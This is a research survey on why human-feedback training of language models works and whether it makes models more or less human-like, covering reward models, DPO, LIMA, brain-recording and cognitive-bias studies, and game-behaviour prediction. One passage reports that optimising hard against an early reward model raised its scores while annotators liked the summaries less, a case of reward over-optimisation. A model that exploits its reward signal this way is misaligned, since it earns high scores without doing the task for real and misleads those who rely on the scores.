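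There is better evidence that people can recognise quality without being able to state a rule for it. The usual automatic measure of a summary, ROUGE, counts how many words it shares with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with annotators on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from imitation-trained models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, for feedback-trained models. Best-of-N selection with ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than selection with a reward model. The reward model was also sensitive to details that word counts miss. Given a summary and a copy with the people's roles swapped, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time.

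The gap between how well people judge and how well they write shrinks when they have a draft to edit. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve existing summaries with small edits, and a separate group preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time.

### Correcting the model's own mistakes

During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to continue text that a competent person wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If its summary opens by naming the wrong person, the examples don't show how to continue, because no competent person opened that way. A person comparing two of the model's own summaries can mark the one with this error as worse.

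Developers can train a model to imitate only its best-rated answers, as OpenAI did with text-davinci-002, an early successor to GPT-3. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback methods, that this discards whatever the model could have learned from the lower-rated ones.

Models also make new mistakes as training changes them. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model more and more strongly to get high scores from an early reward model. Annotators liked the summaries more at first, then less as the scores kept rising. The reward model had not been trained on summaries like these. The team kept collecting comparisons of summaries from newer models, and about 8,700 of the labels used to train the final reward model compared two summaries that both came from a model already trained on feedback.

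Neither founding study tested this explanation directly, which would require training one model on comparisons of its own answers and another on the same number of comparisons of answers from a different source. In InstructGPT, most of the comparisons were between answers from SFT models, so the judgements were out of date by the end of reinforcement learning, but annotators still preferred the final model's answers.

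### Why a judge may be easier to learn than a writer

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from the puzzle that training with a separate reward model on freshly written answers usually works better than DPO, which doesn't need one. In theory, DPO should do at least as well, because a reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the comparisons it learned from, and using it to label new answers can't add more.

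Under ideal conditions, the two routes provably produce the same model. DPO looks for the language model whose implied rewards best fit the comparisons. The longer route first finds the best-fitting rewards and then the language model that is optimal for them. If the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the language model, and training finds the true optimum each time, both routes find the same rewards and so the same model. With a further assumption, the proof also covers training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

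To find out where practice departs from this, the researchers returned to the Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of small open models. They trained one version on the human comparisons with DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 new summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the summaries with the highest and lowest reward. Both versions used the same starting model, number of training steps and settings. With GPT-4o as judge, the version trained on its own summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction. A round of this training also improved a model that had already finished ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

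Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Similarly, it is easier to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall than to choose the right turn at every junction. A reward model judges a finished summary, but a model writing one has to choose each token before the rest exists, so its probabilities must reflect how well every possible continuation would turn out. DPO fits those token probabilities directly, so it has to learn the harder task from a limited number of comparisons. Training a reward model as a first step produces a simple judge that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to find a writer that the judge scores highly.

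Several results fit this account. Separate reward models predicted unseen comparisons better than the rewards implied by DPO, although both started from the same model and learned from the same data. Reward models much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries picked the best of many summaries about as well as reward models as large as that model. Nearly tripling the number of new training pairs hardly changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra pairs simply make training easier.

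If this account is right, the advantage should also vanish when judging is as hard as writing. One test made writing easy by limiting summaries to two words, and the extra round of training raised the win rate by at most about one point. Another test scored summaries with a version of ROUGE. A perfect judge would then need to know the human summary for every post, and a writer who knew it could simply copy it. The extra round brought no improvement in that test.

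The results of both tests can be explained in other ways. A two-word summary gives a model few chances to make a mistake partway through, so the explanation based on a model's own mistakes also predicts a small gain. In the ROUGE test, a reward model that can't predict the wording of the human summary will give poor labels, which is enough to make further training useless.

Another of their experiments leaves some room for that explanation too. When the original comparisons were all between the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, ordinary DPO did about as well as a first round with a reward model. The next round still brought an improvement, and Swamy and colleagues put more weight on that result. They describe their hypothesis as the one they found least evidence against, and they don't rule out smaller roles for the others. Nearly all of their evidence comes from a single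 task.

### Picking out what the base model can already do

The reweighting formula from the previous section suggests another reason why a small amount of feedback has such a large effect. If the starting model already gives good answers some of the time, feedback only has to make them more common.

Stiennon and colleagues found quite direct evidence that their imitation-trained model could already write good summaries, mixed in with worse ones. They used best-of-N selection to pick summaries from this model without changing it. At the same average reward, annotators found these summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning. InstructGPT provides weaker evidence of the same kind. It could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its feedback contained very little of either. These abilities must have come mostly from pretraining, which used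 about 60 times as much computation as reinforcement learning.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the strongest version of this claim in *LIMA*. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" proposed that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training, and had crowd workers compare its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. The workers judged the fine-tuned model's answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The figure was 43% against GPT-4 and 46% against Anthropic's Claude.

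These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so the workers preferred GPT-4 outright in 57% of comparisons. The models were also built on different base models, which may partly explain why LIMA beat DaVinci003. The experiment shows that a small number of good examples can turn a strong base model into a decent assistant. But nobody then gave LIMA preference training, so we don't know how much judgements would have added.

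LIMA learned by imitation, but human judgement had helped choose its examples. The 1,000 examples included 400 highly voted answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and 150 stories that the researchers picked from among Reddit's most upvoted. In a side experiment with a smaller model, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade of the model's answers by half a point on a six-point scale.

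*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) considerably narrowed the gap between base models and their post-trained versions by using a fixed prompt, without changing any weights. The paper also reports that a base model and its post-trained version agree on the most likely next token at most positions. The remaining differences can still matter, since a single token can turn a yes into a no. Prompting also had limits in the InstructGPT study, where two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt for GPT-3. With the better of their prompts, GPT-3 still lost 71% of comparisons with InstructGPT.

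*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) challenged LIMA by comparing two fine-tuned models. One learned from LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other from 1,000 examples of one task, either school mathematics or questions that need several steps of reasoning. The specialised models did far better on their tasks, so learning an assistant's style doesn't bring out everything a base model could do. But 1,000 maths problems may also mostly bring out skills the model already had, so the result is stronger evidence against the word "superficial" than against the idea that fine-tuning selects from existing skills.

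### What came after InstructGPT

Some researchers tried to get more information from each judgement. Fernandes and colleagues note that rankings are easier to collect than scores, but that neither identifies what was wrong with an answer. Written comments provide that information. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people commented on 100 summaries, a model used the comments to rewrite them, and the researchers used the best rewrites for training. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, give or take five percentage points, compared with 35% for InstructGPT's summaries in the same test. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its model was trained for this one task.

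The larger changes since 2022 have been DPO, using models as judges, and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Training on checkable answers fits two of the explanations especially well, because the judge is a simple test instead of a learned model, and it marks the model's own attempts, including its mistakes. Swamy and colleagues point out that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 still learn from answers they produce during training. When a program marks the answers, no person has to recognise a good one, so people's skill at judging can't be the whole reason this kind of training works.

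### Better answers, less like the examples

Nearly all of these experiments measure which answer a judge prefers, and none tests whether a model resembles human thought. In a few side results that compare the models' output with what people had written, the feedback-trained models matched less closely. For example, annotators preferred the feedback-trained summarisers' summaries, but these had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the imitation-trained models' summaries, which means they shared less wording with the posters' own.

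The same thing happened within SFT. Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the example answers, further training made their models worse at predicting unseen answers by the same contractors. But annotators preferred the models that had trained for longer, so the researchers made 16 passes. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that how well LIMA predicted text did not indicate how good its answers were, and they chose the final version by hand.

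## Where feedback-trained models resemble people more

Several teams have compared models with people on grammar mistakes, gambling decisions, similarity judgements and brain recordings. Most found that post-trained models resembled people more than base models did. These comparisons usually measure the effect of post-training as a whole, so the gain may come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), better understanding of the test question or the prompt format rather than human feedback.

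### Making the same grammar mistakes

*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared three versions of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model: the original, an instruction-tuned version and one trained with RLHF. The tests covered subject-verb agreement, judgements of whether sentences are acceptable, and knowledge of how events usually go. The RLHF version was the most human-like, even in its errors. It was also less certain on questions that divided the participants, with more even probabilities across the possible answers.

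That last result can hold even if preference training exaggerates majorities. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on one sentence and 90 to 10 on another. If a model starts out evenly balanced, training at an optimisation strength of β = 4 (0.25 in the many papers that use the inverse) raises people's odds to the fourth power, so the majorities become about 84% and 99.98%. The model would be overconfident on both sentences but less certain about the one that divided people more.

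The publication is a one-page abstract without figures, and in 2025 the same researchers still listed the full paper as an unpublished manuscript. Outsiders therefore can't check how large the advantage was on acceptability or event knowledge, or by how much the RLHF version outperformed the instruction-tuned one.

In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) tested subject-verb agreement by giving models fragments such as "The dog with the cats" and comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. They varied whether each noun was singular or plural and whether the second noun was in a prepositional phrase ("with the cats") or a relative clause ("who ate the cakes"). With a set of filler sentences, this made nine sentence types. In an earlier experiment, people did worst when a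 plural noun came between a singular subject and its verb.

The RLHF-trained model, text-davinci-003, had trouble with the same sentences as people. Across the nine sentence types, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with people's, compared with −0.04 for the original davinci. On sentences like "The dog with the cats", the original was right 97% of the time and text-davinci-003 only 28%. The original did relatively badly on relative clauses, including "The dogs who ate the cakes", where both nouns are plural and nothing should mislead it.

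With only nine sentence types, chance could strongly affect the correlations. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.46 to 0.97 for text-davinci-003 and −0.69 to 0.64 for davinci. A correlation also ignores the overall number of errors. Someone who said "the dog with the cats are" nearly three times out of four would make unusually many errors for an English speaker, but their errors could still correlate highly with other people's if they found the same sentences hard.

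Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues attribute the change to RLHF, which they say seems to be the main difference between the two models. But text-davinci-003 had also gone through SFT, and OpenAI classed it as GPT-3.5, a later generation that may have had different pretraining data. The prompt may also have contributed, because it copied the instructions given to people, including the hint that the answer was "is" or "are", and the original davinci had never been trained to follow instructions.

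The researchers suggest that the training text already contained agreement errors and that annotators may have unconsciously favoured answers containing them. This fits how preference training reweights what a model can already do. But annotators would have to see such errors fairly often, and a model that gets these sentences right 97% of the time would rarely make them.

A separate study of grammar found no further gain from reinforcement learning. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. It measured the difference in negative log-probability between the two sentences, then correlated that difference with how much people accepted one sentence over the other. Less probable sentences have a higher negative log-probability, so a correlation closer to −1 means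 a closer match with people. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated answers, and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The later model was, if anything, slightly worse. This doesn't contradict the 2024 abstract, because text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings and the comparison doesn't include the original davinci.

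In grammar too, matching the normative standard is different from matching people's actual judgments. In one test, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the linguists who designed the test had marked as ungrammatical.

### Patience, risk and exploration

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more human-like in *CogBench*. They put 35 models through seven psychology experiments and derived ten measures of behaviour, such as how much a model discounts delayed rewards and whether it explores unfamiliar options. They then used the ten measures as coordinates to calculate each model's distance from the average person. Models with RLHF were 11.7% closer on average.

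They also plotted the models on a two-dimensional chart, where those with RLHF appeared about twice as similar to people. The researchers warn that this method is mainly for visualisation, so the 11.7% is the better figure. But it is still a difference between two groups' averages, and the groups can differ in much more than RLHF. Even Meta's Llama 2 chat models, which can each be compared with a base model, had received conversational fine-tuning as well as RLHF.

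A smaller average distance can also hide large changes in the wrong direction. In one experiment, players inflate a virtual balloon that earns more with each pump but may burst. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version scored equally well, but one took extreme risks and the other took none. Given a choice between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, the base model was short-sighted and the chat version was unusually patient. People usually prefer immediate rewards, and GPT-4 behaved similarly. None of the seven best-known models was human-like on most of the ten measures.

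*CogBench* measures whether a model's overall style of play resembles an average person's, not whether the model can predict each choice a person makes. Binz and colleagues later tested prediction on a much larger collection that includes some of the same kinds of experiment, and post-trained models did worse than base models. However, Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted better in one-shot games and lotteries.

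### Grouping concepts as people do

The largest study to find a closer match compared how models and people represent objects. Studdiford and co-authors used 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, who had looked at sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. The judgements covered 1,854 objects, of which the researchers selected 128, including a lion, a banjo and a waffle. They gave 77 open models a slightly different task, asking each model which of two objects was more similar to a third for 35,000 sets.

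From each set of judgements, the researchers built a map in 30 dimensions that placed objects close together if people, or the model, often judged them similar. Two such maps can agree perfectly but have different orientations and scales, like two street plans of the same city with north in different places. Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and resizes the model's map to bring its points as close as possible to the matching points on the human map. The score is

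R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (total squared spread of the human points).

A score of 1 means the maps coincide, and 0 means the model's map is no more useful than placing every object at the same point. The best model, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.49, which left about half of the human map's spread unexplained.

Instruction-tuned models scored higher on average, by far more than chance would normally produce (t = 5.11). Instruction tuning was also the strongest predictor in a regression that accounted for model size, amount of training data and other features, adding about 0.13 to R². Its effect was larger, about 0.24, when the researchers repeated the study with 213 emotion words.

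However, the researchers built each map from a model's answers, not from its internal embeddings. A model that misunderstands the question produces a poor map, however well it represents the concepts. The base version of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.14, and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.46. Flan-T5-large, an older instruction-tuned model with under a billion parameters, scored 0.20. The Gemma base model has surely learned that a lion is more like a hyena than a banjo, so it seems more likely that it often failed to answer the question properly, even though the researchers added the word "Answer:" to help base models.

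Other results support this reading. Scores on a test of following instructions had a correlation of 0.68 with R², and base models in particular matched people less well than their scores on a difficult reasoning benchmark would suggest. Word vectors from fastText, a much simpler system that can't follow instructions, matched the human map notably well. Post-training could have changed how models use their knowledge of concepts without changing the knowledge itself much. A researcher who wants a model to answer surveys still needs it to follow the question, but that ability isn't the same as having human-like concepts.

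*Cat, Rat, Meow* avoids this problem by reading embeddings directly. It uses 2,539 sets of three words. For each set, at least 17 people judged which of two words was closer to the third, and the paper checks whether the model's embeddings match the majority's choice. Individual people agreed with the majority 82% of the time. For each model, the researchers report the layer that matched best.

| Model | Base embeddings | Instruction-tuned embeddings | Instruction-tuned answers |
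|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Minitron 4B | 59% | 78% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77% | 82% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| OpenELM 450M | 82% | 81% | 0% |

The smallest Qwen model shows how much answers and embeddings can differ. After instruction tuning, its embeddings matched the human majority about as often as an individual person does, but its answers were no better than chance. OpenELM's score of 0% means only that it almost never answered in the required form.

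Instruction tuning made a large difference for Qwen and Minitron but little for Llama and OpenELM. The input format might explain the gains, because the researchers gave base models each word on its own but put it inside a chat template, as a user's message, for instruction-tuned models. Misunderstanding the question can't explain them, since the models didn't have to answer anything to produce embeddings.

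The pattern across sizes makes this explanation more plausible. The Qwen base models scored 66% or 67% at all four sizes tested, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, well below the score of a base OpenELM model with 450 million parameters. It would be odd for every size of Qwen to have learned equally poor concepts. Language models often treat the first token of a text unusually, and a word can be that token only when it is given without a chat template. Testing both versions on identical input would show whether this explanation is correct.

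Some differences from people remained after instruction tuning. People matched "surfboard" with "pier", while the best layer of every instruction-tuned model matched it with "toothbrush". The researchers suspect that people often match things by association and models by category, but they have only a few examples. Training directly on human similarity judgements might reduce such differences.

### Closer to brain recordings but not to reading times

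Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) report the clearest gain that can't come from understanding a question or from a chat template, in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*. They gave models the same stories and sentences that people had read or heard in a brain scanner. For each layer of a model, they fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity in language areas from the layer's internal activity. They tested the formula on recordings not used in the fitting and scored it by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Each model's result is the score of its best layer.

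The study covered 8 base models and 17 instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning raised the average score by 6.2% in relative terms, with gains of 3.8% to 8.0% on the three sets of recordings. For example, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 0.220, and Vicuna, an assistant built on it, scored 0.229. The larger models improved little, perhaps because their base versions were already close to the best score that such noisy recordings allow. No experiment had more than nine participants.

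To find out why the scores rose, Aw and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the same 52,000 examples, one with the instructions and one without. Brain similarity rose in both, but more with the instructions. So the extra text helped, and learning to connect instructions with answers helped further. Neither copy was trained on preference data. Almost all of the study's other instruction-tuned models had also been trained with SFT only. The exception was StableVicuna, which adds RLHF to Vicuna, but a single model isn't enough to show what RLHF generally does.

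The same models didn't consistently get better at predicting how people read. The researchers tested this with reading times from 179 people who had read ten stories word by word. Readers tend to slow down at unexpected words, so a model that gives those words low probabilities should predict where they slow down. Half of the instruction-tuned models predicted reading times only as well as their base models, or worse. Instruction tuning can therefore make a model's internal activity better at predicting brain activity without making its word probabilities better at predicting behaviour.

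One reason may be that the two scores measure models differently. The brain score uses a fitted formula that can draw on any useful information in a layer, so it can rise when a model represents more information, even if the model doesn't use that information as people do. Brain similarity correlated strongly with model size (0.95) and with scores on a broad knowledge test (0.81), but neither model size nor test score was significantly related to how well the models predicted reading times.

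### Models tested before and after preference training

The comparisons in an appendix to Studdiford's study come closest to isolating preference training. For a few open models, the researchers ran the object-similarity test on the separate versions developers had released after SFT and after DPO. The last column shows the version after reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
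|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | no such stage |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Tulu 3 8B | not tested | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

Tulu 3 is an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The study's appendix appears to mislabel the finished version as a Llama base model and Meta's own assistant as the last stage, based on matching scores in the study's full ranking. The table above uses the corrected labels.

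R² rose during preference training (DPO) in all four models, by 0.01 to 0.08. In the three models with a base version, SFT added an average of 0.10 and DPO added 0.035, about a quarter of the combined gain. Later reinforcement learning made little difference to R² in two models but undid much of the earlier gain in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. In a smaller model, AMD-OLMo 1B, R² barely changed over SFT and DPO together, going from 0.113 to 0.108.

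This is modest evidence that preference training can bring a model's similarity judgements closer to people's. The researchers compared only four models and treat the comparison as qualitative, and two of the gains are tiny. The scores also depend on how well each version answers the question, which DPO may improve without changing how the model represents a lion or a banjo. Reading the embeddings of the SFT and DPO versions directly, with identical input, would separate the two effects.

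## Where feedback-trained models resemble people less

Two large comparisons from 2026 found that post-training usually makes models worse at predicting what people do. Smaller studies of word associations, reading and cognitive biases had more mixed results.

### Predicting 26 million responses

Binz and colleagues built Psych-201, the largest collection of its kind, by asking other researchers on social media for data from their experiments. Its 25.9 million responses come from tasks that include lottery choices, memory tests and moral dilemmas. Each transcript contains one participant's whole session, including the instructions and every response, so a model can use a person's earlier responses to predict the next one. The researchers tested the models only on participants they had set aside, at most 100 per dataset.

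They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Suppose 70% of people accept an offer and 30% refuse it. A model that puts acceptance at 70% has an expected loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that puts it at 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that puts it at 95% has a loss of 0.93. A model can therefore give the more popular choice the higher probability and still score worse than a coin flip, because that probability is too high.

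The base model resembled people more in almost every direct comparison in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Cohen's d, the difference between two models' average losses divided by the spread of those losses, averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small. If the losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random loss from the instruction-tuned model was higher than a random loss from the base model about 53% of the time.

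The gap has grown over successive generations of Qwen, the only family for which this trend is reported. For instruction-tuned models, it averaged 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer assistants may not predict people worse than older ones, since the base models improved over the same period. The best predictor overall was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B. Its average loss was 1.557, equivalent to giving every human response a probability of about 21%.

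Post-training lowered the match in every type of experiment, by different amounts. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* gives average gaps of 0.18 for psycholinguistics (experiments on how people process language), 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language experiments because they are models of human language, and that training for correct answers overwrites human-like shortcuts and biases in reasoning. They did not test either explanation directly.

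Researchers who want an assistant to imitate a particular person often describe that person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues tried this with details such as age, gender, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, written as an interview. The descriptions made almost no difference, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 for both base and instruction-tuned models. The participant's earlier responses may already have given the models most of the useful information.

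### Overconfidence is only part of the problem

Preference training tends to exaggerate majorities, so overconfidence is an obvious possible cause of the weaker match with people. In the 70/30 example, a model whose probability for the majority choice rose from 70% to 95% would have a much higher loss, even though it still predicted the same choice as more likely.

Binz and colleagues checked this by measuring accuracy, the share of responses for which the model's most likely option was the one the person chose. The 70% model and the 95% model would both be right for 70% of people. If post-training had only raised the probability of the option each model already ranked first, accuracy would have stayed the same. It fell on the experiments with a fixed set of options, so post-training must sometimes change which option is ranked first to one that fewer people chose. Preference training can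 also cause this, because when annotators prefer the rarer of two answers, it can make that answer the more likely one.

The accuracy check shows that overconfidence isn't the only cause of the loss, but it doesn't measure how much overconfidence contributes. A simple test would be to soften each model's probabilities by whatever amount best fits a separate set of human responses, then compare the models again. Any remaining gap would come from the models favouring the wrong options.

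The prompt format doesn't explain the loss either. The main results come from plain transcripts, which might seem to favour base models. Putting the transcripts into the assistants' own chat templates made the assistants predict people even less well, particularly in the Qwen3 family.

### Base models win once a game has a history

Shapira and colleagues found a much more lopsided result in games that last several rounds. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale recommends products over 20 rounds, and a buyer decides whether to believe the recommendations. The other games were a price negotiation and two classic games played for ten rounds. One of the classic games was the prisoner's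 dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

The models received the rules and the conversation so far. The researchers excluded a pair of models if either gave less than 80% of its probability to valid decisions, or if neither model's predictions reached a correlation of 0.3 with people's choices. They also ran the test on single-round games and on choices between two lotteries. The table shows how often each type of model had the higher correlation with people's choices.

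| Human decisions | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-player games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models matched people more closely in 213 of 235 comparisons across the four kinds of multi-round game, while post-trained models did better by about 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. Many of the models share a developer or much of their training, so the 235 comparisons provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. These counts also don't show how large the differences were. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap in correlation was 0.43 in negotiation and 0.36 in bargaining, but only 0.11 in the repeated two-player games.

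In the main comparison, each model received the format it was made for, plain text for base models and a chat template for assistants. When both received plain text, base models still won 5.0 to 1. When both received the assistant's chat template, base models won 5.3 to 1, although they had never been trained on it. Rewording the prompt changed little. Base models won 105 of 108 comparisons with an instruction to predict what a human would do, and 100 of 106 with a description of a selfish player.

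The reversal also appeared within single games. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models were ahead in 61 comparisons and base models in 32. From the second round onwards, base models led 82 to 4. The pattern was similar but weaker in persuasion. In negotiation, post-trained models led 39 to 33 in the first round, and base models led 56 to 1 afterwards.

This also helps explain why economic games showed the smallest loss in Psych-201. That collection includes both the one-shot games and the repeated two-player games that Shapira and colleagues used, so its average combines games where post-training helped and games where it hurt, at least by their measure.

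### What people endorse and what they do

Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to what annotators reward. Annotators approve of answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, so preference training shifts a model towards the behaviour people endorse. But over several rounds, real players bluff, punish a bad offer or give up on a partner who cheated them, and an assistant gives these moves too little probability. When players have no history with each other, they have less reason to depart from the endorsed behaviour, so the same shift improves the assistant's predictions.

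The researchers argue that simple forgetting can't be the main cause, since a model that had lost its knowledge of human behaviour should do worse everywhere. They also found a more direct sign of the shift in the one-shot games. For each game they calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Its predictions correlated at 0.62 with people's choices. Post-trained models were closer to the equilibrium than their base models in 59 of 76 pairs, with an average correlation of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models.

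"Normative" can mean rational or moral, and the two standards can conflict. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, but a person asked which answer is fairer or more considerate would probably choose cooperation. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that off-the-shelf models playing economic games cooperated too much and responded too little to incentives, which is hard to describe as a shift towards equilibrium. Predictions closer to the equilibrium could come from training on correct answers or textbook examples instead of from annotators' approval. Shapira and colleagues note that one-shot games are common in textbooks and that post-training may reinforce textbook answers.

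History could also explain the difference. The settings in which people depart from norms are mostly the ones with a long transcript, and base models learn to continue a long text in the same vein. A player who has rejected three offers may well reject the fourth, and a base model could predict that from the earlier rejections without having learned anything about retaliation. Testing one-shot games in which most people violate the norm, and repeated games in which people mostly follow it, would help separate the two explanations.

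It is also unclear how far the result extends. The human players in all four multi-round games faced language models or strategies derived from one, though they weren't told so for certain. Players had only two or three options at a time, so the result may not hold when people can choose any price or bid. All 120 pairs have publicly available weights, because companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models.

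### Less variety in what words mean

People differ in what a word brings to mind as well as in what they choose. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether models reproduce this variety. In one task, people had twice picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". If each person's two picks are similar but different people's picks are far apart, people probably have different ideas of the word, whereas the variety may be mostly noise if one person's picks differ as much as different people's do.

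The researchers created 150 simulated participants for each model, either by describing different people in the prompt or by adding randomness, and calculated the average gap between these two kinds of variation. People scored 15.82, higher than any model. Models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than comparable models without it. That difference is small next to the human score, so preference training can't explain most of the missing variety.

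A second task asked which of two animals, or two American politicians, was more similar to a third. The researchers estimated the probability that a group of participants held more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference-trained models scored about 0.08 lower than the other models, and models generally did not disagree more about politicians than about animals, as people did. The Gemma models were an exception in both tasks, because the preference-trained version sometimes showed at least as much variety.

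This study comes closer than most to isolating the effect of preference training, because it mostly compares preference-trained models with models fine-tuned in other ways, rather than with base models. But four of its five preference-trained models learned from AI judgements. The fifth, Meta's Llama 2 chat model, was trained on human feedback, but its base version gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of both tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence about human feedback specifically. All the models also had only 7 billion parameters.

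### Reading times point both ways

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested how well 26 models predict the time people spend reading each word. The reading times came from an eye-tracking dataset and the same collection of stories that Aw and colleagues used. The standard predictor is surprisal, −log₂ of the probability a model gives a word, so a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The researchers first predicted reading times from word length and frequency, then measured how much adding surprisal improved the prediction. They repeated this with two measures of the model's uncertainty before each word.

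The paper's abstract says that instruction-tuned models are often worse at this prediction than base models, and later work, including a paper by Binz and colleagues, cites it for that finding. The detailed results are more evenly split. Instruction tuning worsened the prediction in 19 of 34 comparisons and improved it in 15. With surprisal, it improved the prediction in 8 of 14.

Kuribayashi and colleagues make a stronger case by comparing models that predict text equally well. Base models that are better at predicting text tend to be worse at predicting human reading times, perhaps because they anticipate words that surprise human readers. Instruction tuning usually made models worse at predicting text, so by this pattern it should have made them better at predicting reading times. But in 32 of the 34 comparisons, the tuned models predicted reading times worse than expected for base models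 equally good at predicting text.

The study's results also hint at a difference between training methods. Falcon models, which had only supervised fine-tuning, improved in 9 of 12 comparisons, while Llama 2 chat models, which also had RLHF, got worse in 12 of 18. The researchers suggest that RLHF might do particular harm but warn that the two model families differ in many other ways. The GPT-3.5 results were mixed. Text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, predicted the eye-tracking data less well than the supervised text-davinci-002 (8.91 against 9.35, where higher is better) but the stories better (5.83 against 5.30).

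The gain in brain similarity that Aw and colleagues found may not be general either. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites 2025 work by Gao and co-authors in which larger base models matched brain responses better, but instruction-tuned models had no advantage over base models of the same size.

### Stronger biases, but not always human ones

A cognitive bias is a consistent tendency to make illogical or inconsistent choices. Since people have many such biases, a model that acquires one might be becoming more human. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tests models for biases using classic experiments. In one, people choose between a gamble with a higher average payout and a safer option with a lower one. When the safer option becomes certain, such as $3,000 for sure against an 80% chance of $4,000, many people switch to it. The bias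 score is how much more often the model makes the biased choice after this kind of change.

The original GPT-3 model davinci scored 0.00 on this certainty effect, text-davinci-002 scored 0.24 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.67. Scores also rose for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Mistral and T5 models also showed increases after instruction tuning. Of the three GPT-3 models, only text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF, so human feedback is a plausible cause of the larger part of the rise in the certainty effect.

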